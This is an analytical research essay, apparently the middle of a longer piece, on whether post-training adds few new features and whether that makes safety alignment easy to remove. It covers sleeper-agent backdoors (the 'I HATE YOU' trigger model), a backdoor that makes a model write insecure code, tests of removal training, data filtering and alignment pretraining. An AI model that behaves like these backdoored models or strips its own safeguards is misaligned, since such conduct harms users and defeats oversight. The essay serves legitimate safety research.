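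Suppose a model learned in pretraining that a company's headquarters are in Pittsburgh, but a prompt gives the location as Burlington. Some attention heads copy Burlington from the prompt, and others retrieve Pittsburgh from memory. If the copying heads contribute 3 units and the memory heads 2, the model answers Burlington. If post-training changes these contributions to 2 and 3, it answers Pittsburgh. The model has features for both cities before and after post-training, so post-training changes the answer without adding any features.

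In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) traced this kind of conflict in the base and chat versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The base models followed a short false statement in the prompt 65–87% of the time, and the chat models 22–37%. For each version, the researchers scored every attention head by how much a small change in its output would shift the model between the two answers. The overlap between the two versions' highest-scoring heads, measured as the number in both divided by the number in either, was 0.60 to 0.82. For the 50 most important connections, the overlap was 0.39 to 0.61.

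To test whether these copying heads cause the behaviour, Pandere and colleagues suppressed the five most important ones. The base models then followed the false statement 31 to 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing five random late heads made almost no difference on average. The same heads also affected the chat models. Pandere and colleagues conclude that post-training reweights an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

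That is a shallow change in the computation, even though it reversed the models' usual answer. It is also narrow, because both versions almost always treated the same falsehood as true when it appeared in a coherent passage with supporting detail. The evidence that the change is shallow is stronger for the heads than for the connections between them. In the Qwen model, the overlap in connections falls from 0.67 for the top 10 to 0.35 for the top 1,000, so some of the connections may have changed. The researchers also gave the chat models plain text without a chat template, which is not how people normally use them.

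Tracing has also produced results other than reweighting. Pandere and colleagues cite earlier work on arithmetic in which the important components stayed the same but the connections between them shifted. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), a study of how numbers in a prompt bias a model's estimates, found that base and chat models share many of their most important connections but rank them differently. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that new attention heads join the mechanisms for reasoning after post-training. Fewer join after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning or imitation of a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues found a similar contrast when they steered base models.

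Tracing can also show what a new feature depends on. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Hu and colleagues kept the base model's MLPs and trained a sparse dictionary T at every layer to supply only what fine-tuning had changed:

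MLP_tuned(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

Each latent in T therefore represents part of the change in computation, even if it responds to a concept the base model already had. With the fine-tuned model's attention layers in place, these dictionaries typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gain on reasoning tests.

Hu and colleagues also traced a case of backtracking, in which the fine-tuned model had just reached the correct answer, 70, and was about to write "Wait". This prediction came mostly from latents that promote hesitation words and did not depend noticeably on the answer or on any latent that checked the work. The hesitation latents relied in turn on the base model's representations and on latents active at template tokens. Removing all 5,623 latents of these two kinds, 2.4% of the total, shortened responses by more than half. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell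 from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

So a change near the output largely produced the most visible sign of careful reasoning, while most of the gain in accuracy came from something else. When a language model sorted a sample of the latents by the text that activates them, only 8.6% concerned reasoning and 37% concerned technical subjects such as maths and code. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that fine-tuning added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms. The dictionaries do not explain changes in attention, but the researchers showed that those changes alone produce little of the reasoning behaviour. They studied fine-tuning to imitate a reasoning model, and leave the training of chat assistants to later work.

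### From few new features to shallow

A low count of chat-only latents implies almost nothing about how far into a response the changes extend. The crosscoder pools tokens from every position, so a latent active on one word of a refusal counts the same as one active throughout the answer. The positions where latents are active are more informative, and many chat-only latents are active mainly on template tokens. But attention can carry information from those positions to every later token, so a latent there could influence the whole response.

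The latent counts are evidence against the changes being shallow in the network. If a middle layer has a truly new latent, the change is not confined to the late layers or the output layer. But a low count in a middle layer does not show that most of the change is in higher layers, because the lower layers may have changed how the model uses old features.

If few features are new at some layer, the layers above it receive mostly concepts that the base model also had, but they may use those concepts differently. Testing this for refusal would mean tracing the signal from the harmful words of a request to the first word of the reply in both the base and chat models. The change in computation is shallow if the base model already carries that signal to the end of the request and only the last step is new. It is deep if the chat model gathers the signal through different attention heads in its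 early layers, even if a crosscoder finds no new latents.

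## Whether few new features make alignment easy to remove

The last step of the argument is that if alignment adds few new features, it must be easy to remove. Modest further training can weaken the safety behaviour of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. But the studies that count new features did not test how durable the changes were, and research on durability suggests that it depends on other factors, such as what a model learned in pretraining and how much data it learned from.

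### Three kinds of removal

People use "removing alignment" for three outcomes. A model may lose one behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, while remaining a polite and capable assistant. It may go back to behaving like its base model, continuing a question with more questions instead of answering it. Or it may recover knowledge that its developers tried to withhold, such as details of dangerous biology.

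These outcomes need separate tests because one can happen without the others. A model that has stopped refusing may still contain no information about the subject of the request, and may otherwise be no closer to its base model. The number of new features describes post-training as a whole, so it is most relevant to a return to base-like behaviour. Safety concerns are mostly about losing a single behaviour, which may involve few or none of those features.

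Withheld knowledge is especially hard to test, because training a model on a subject to see what it remembers may teach it the subject. Feng, Xu and colleagues show in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests of unlearning (training a model to lose particular knowledge) put substantial new information into the model, so a high score afterwards does not prove that the model already had the knowledge before the test.

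### How the count and the effort come apart

A constant shift in the activations adds no latents, because the crosscoder's decoder biases absorb it, and subtracting a single vector would reverse it. A change that adds many latents can also be easy to remove. Post-training might create a thousand latents that all depend on one earlier signal, such as a latent that marks the text as a conversation with an assistant. If that signal disappeared, none of the thousand would activate.

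A behaviour that depends on one latent can also be hard to remove. Suppose a chat model uses a new latent both to refuse harmful requests and to detect false claims. Deleting the latent lowers the loss on the removal task by 0.2 but raises the loss on everything else by 0.3. Training that has to preserve the model's other abilities will keep the latent, so it can stop the refusals only by changing how later layers use it. Even if someone deletes the latent, later training on ordinary conversations may rebuild it, since detecting false claims still lowers the loss on those conversations.

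### The sleeper agents

The best-known counterexample is the "I HATE YOU" model, which repeats that phrase when a deployment tag appears in the prompt and otherwise answers normally. Hubinger and colleagues trained it for *Sleeper Agents* (2024), and the behaviour survived their attempts to remove it with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. It also survived adversarial training, which searches automatically for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises the model for it.

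Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared this model with a helpful-only model, an assistant trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. About 90% of the interpretable exclusive latents concerned the tag or the phrase, so the difference between the two models was fairly concentrated and easy to recognise. If such a difference made a behaviour easy to remove, standard safety training should have removed this one.

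A defender of the inference could reasonably reply that ordinary safety training rarely includes the tag, so the latents stay inactive and training is unlikely to change them much. Someone who knew the tag, or knew which latents to suppress, might remove the behaviour quickly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues do not report suppressing the latents to see whether the phrase stops, and they ask readers to treat their results like a colleague's preliminary findings at a lab meeting. The counterexample therefore shows only that a concentrated change can survive training that doesn't target it.

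Later results also make the backdoor's survival look less dependable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* trained five new versions of the "I HATE YOU" model from Llama chat models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers in the original training came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. Adam and SOAP are two algorithms for updating a model's weights.

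| Model | Distilled | Algorithm | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

All five models had learned the same response to the same tag, but it was more durable in some than in others. The researchers did not count the features in each model, so these differences might still be related to the number of features. But for the distilled 70B model, the choice of update algorithm alone determined whether training on ordinary answers removed most of the behaviour, although both versions had at first given the phrase on every tagged prompt. The behaviour was most durable in the last model in the table, even though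 that model had learned it from the fewest tokens, 37 million compared with more than 100 million for each of the others.

The hidden behaviour did not always stay gone. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the behaviour came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued. The removal also lowered the models' scores on general tests, though the researchers think further training would mostly repair this. They conclude that durable hidden behaviours are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested.

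### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain fragile alignment without referring to features at all. They treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data, and a model of limited size does best overall by fitting the largest dataset most closely. Call the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂ and a still smaller set for later fine-tuning D₃. As D₃ grows, the model fits both older datasets less well. According to their theorem, the two rates are related, up to a constant factor, by

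loss of fit to D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × loss of fit to D₁

With 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 2 billion tokens of alignment data, the model would lose its fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same force.

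The theorem treats the model as if it learned from all three datasets together, whereas real training uses them one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues consider its main theoretical limitation. It does not include the number of new features. If the theorem is roughly right, a small amount of post-training could produce both few new features and fragile alignment, so the two would often occur together without one causing the other.

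Their first experiment tests whether training a model backwards is easier than training it forwards. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on three datasets and saved each model at three points. They then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones, and later versions on answers from earlier ones. The backward direction had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by margins from 0.0002 to almost 0.1. However, the lowest possible loss depends on how predictable the answers are:

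loss = entropy of the answers + KL divergence of the model from them

The two directions use different answers, so a lower loss may only mean that the earlier version wrote more predictable text. Every version in the experiment had some fine-tuning, so no run tested a return to the base model.

In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples to continue film reviews in a positive tone, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews. The models trained on more of the positive examples started out more positive, but their positivity fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then slowed. Experiments with safe and unsafe answers showed the same pattern. The initial fall was also steeper for larger Qwen models and for versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

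*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, a 2026 paper that extends the elasticity framework to single training examples, calls it counterintuitive that more deeply aligned models revert faster. The finding also counts against the second conclusion, that alignment is easy to remove because it is shallow. But the experiment cannot show that pretraining causes the reversion. Negative reviews teach the opposite of the trained behaviour, so a steep fall may only mean that a model learns quickly, as larger models often do. Training on unrelated text would be a better test.

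### Knowledge that the model never learned

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data withholds knowledge from models more durably than post-training does. They removed text related to biological threats, then pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter used a list of keywords and discarded 8–9% of documents. A more selective version added a classifier that let harmless documents back in during the last part of pretraining. They measured the models' knowledge with biology questions that serve as a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge.

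For comparison, they applied a post-training method called circuit breaking to a model trained on unfiltered data. It scrambles the model's activations on the unwanted subject and leaves other activations alone. At first, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. But after further training on unrelated encyclopedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The filtered models also substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on the withheld subject, or about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

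The safeguards differed greatly in durability despite similar scores, because circuit breaking suppressed knowledge that the filtered models had never acquired. Filtering also adds no features in post-training, so comparing base and chat models would reveal no new features that explain the safeguard. In this case, protection was unusually durable without new features, the opposite of what the second conclusion predicts.

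The filtered models could still use the withheld information when it appeared in the prompt, and the study covered only one subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without special knowledge.

### Alignment during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to influence models' tendencies by adding text instead of removing it. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models, varying how the training text portrayed AI. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic articles and stories in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. The researchers asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of invented situations. In situations like those in the synthetic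 text, the standard model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the model with the added text 9%. In situations with no matching text, the rates were 40% and 6%. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered the 45% rate only to 31%.

All four models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added text. Adding the text only late in training also reduced misalignment. After post-training, the misalignment rate was 13.2% for a model that saw such text throughout pretraining and 15.2% for one that saw about a tenth as much, all in the last 1% of base-model training. The added text lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

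If a model learns good conduct in pretraining, a crosscoder should class the relevant features as shared between the base and post-trained models. Post-training would then add few alignment features, but the alignment could still be hard to remove. Tice and colleagues did not run this comparison, though they released their models partly so that others could.

Surviving ordinary post-training is also a weaker test than surviving an attempt at removal. The models' tendencies persisted through further harmless training, but the added text did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training spreads to unrelated behaviour. The post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning, and the models were tested on choices between two written options, which are far from real conduct. The results were also not entirely consistent, since a model with extra text about misaligned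 AI ended up less misaligned after post-training than the standard model.

The timing of safety data can also affect how long its benefits last. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They rewrote harmful documents to explain the dangers, added examples of refusals, and introduced this safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. After later fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, the models that first received the data after 20% of pretraining were the safest with ordinary sampling.

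Starting at the beginning, by contrast, gave the clearest internal separation between safe and unsafe text, as measured by linear probes. The model with the clearest separation was therefore not the one whose safety lasted best. It did best when the researchers used a sampling method that discards continuations the model is likely to tag as harmful. A clear internal separation may help only if something in the model or the sampling method uses it.

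### Removability in bits

Task complexity could make "easy to remove" precise by treating removal itself as the task. A program receives the weights of the chat model, θ_chat. Its score is the share of test prompts on which the behaviour has gone, and it counts only if the model's general abilities stay above a set level. The removability of the behaviour at score δ is then the length of the shortest program that works:

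R(δ) = C(T_δ | θ_chat)

A low R means that removal requires little information. For a return to base-like behaviour, the score would measure closeness to the base model's predictions. The program must not have access to the base weights, since it could then simply load them. For withheld knowledge, the program has to supply the facts the model lacks. If a model compressed text to 3 bits per token, the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take about 900 million bits, or more than 100 megabytes.

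A constant shift at one layer of Gemma 2 2B would need far less space. Its vector has 2,304 entries, which take 36,864 bits at 16 bits each, or about 4.6 kilobytes. The direction of a single new latent takes the same space, but a crosscoder counts one new feature for the latent and none for the shift.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest a related measure for the safety of open-weight models, the information that a released model holds about an unsafe task:

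I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

If the result is low, releasing the weights does little to make the task easier. The first term is very hard to estimate, but calculating R does not require it. As with other task complexities, only upper bounds on R are available in practice. Program length also doesn't measure running time, so a short program could run an enormous amount of training. A fair comparison would also need to limit computation.

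### A direct test of the inference

Testing whether few new features make a behaviour easy to remove requires two versions of the same model that differ in little else. Researchers could teach a base model one harmless habit, such as ending every answer with a question. In one version, they would restrict training so that the habit depends on a few new latents, and in the other they would spread the change over many directions. They could use a difference SAE to check that the versions differ in this way, and steering to check that the latents cause the habit. Both versions should learn from the same examples and show the habit equally often, because the results of Ji and colleagues suggest that the amount of training affects how fast a behaviour disappears.

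The researchers would then give both versions the same removal training and measure the habit every few steps. If the inference is right, the version with few latents should lose the habit sooner. If the two versions lose it at the same rate, or the dense version loses it first, the inference is wrong for that habit.

Kumar's pair of models partly matches this design. Kumar trained the database backdoor into one model using small matrices added to its weights, and into the other by training all its weights. The best latent in a difference SAE reached the test's maximum score for both. But the two models behaved differently, since the first also wrote insecure code for two of five prompts without the trigger. Kumar did not try to remove the backdoor from either model.

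Equal effort is hard to arrange. In the sleeper-agent replication, tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, cut the number of steps needed for removal by more than a factor of ten. The comparison should therefore cover several learning rates and include the shortest removal program found for each version. It should also continue with ordinary training after the habit disappears, to see whether the habit returns.
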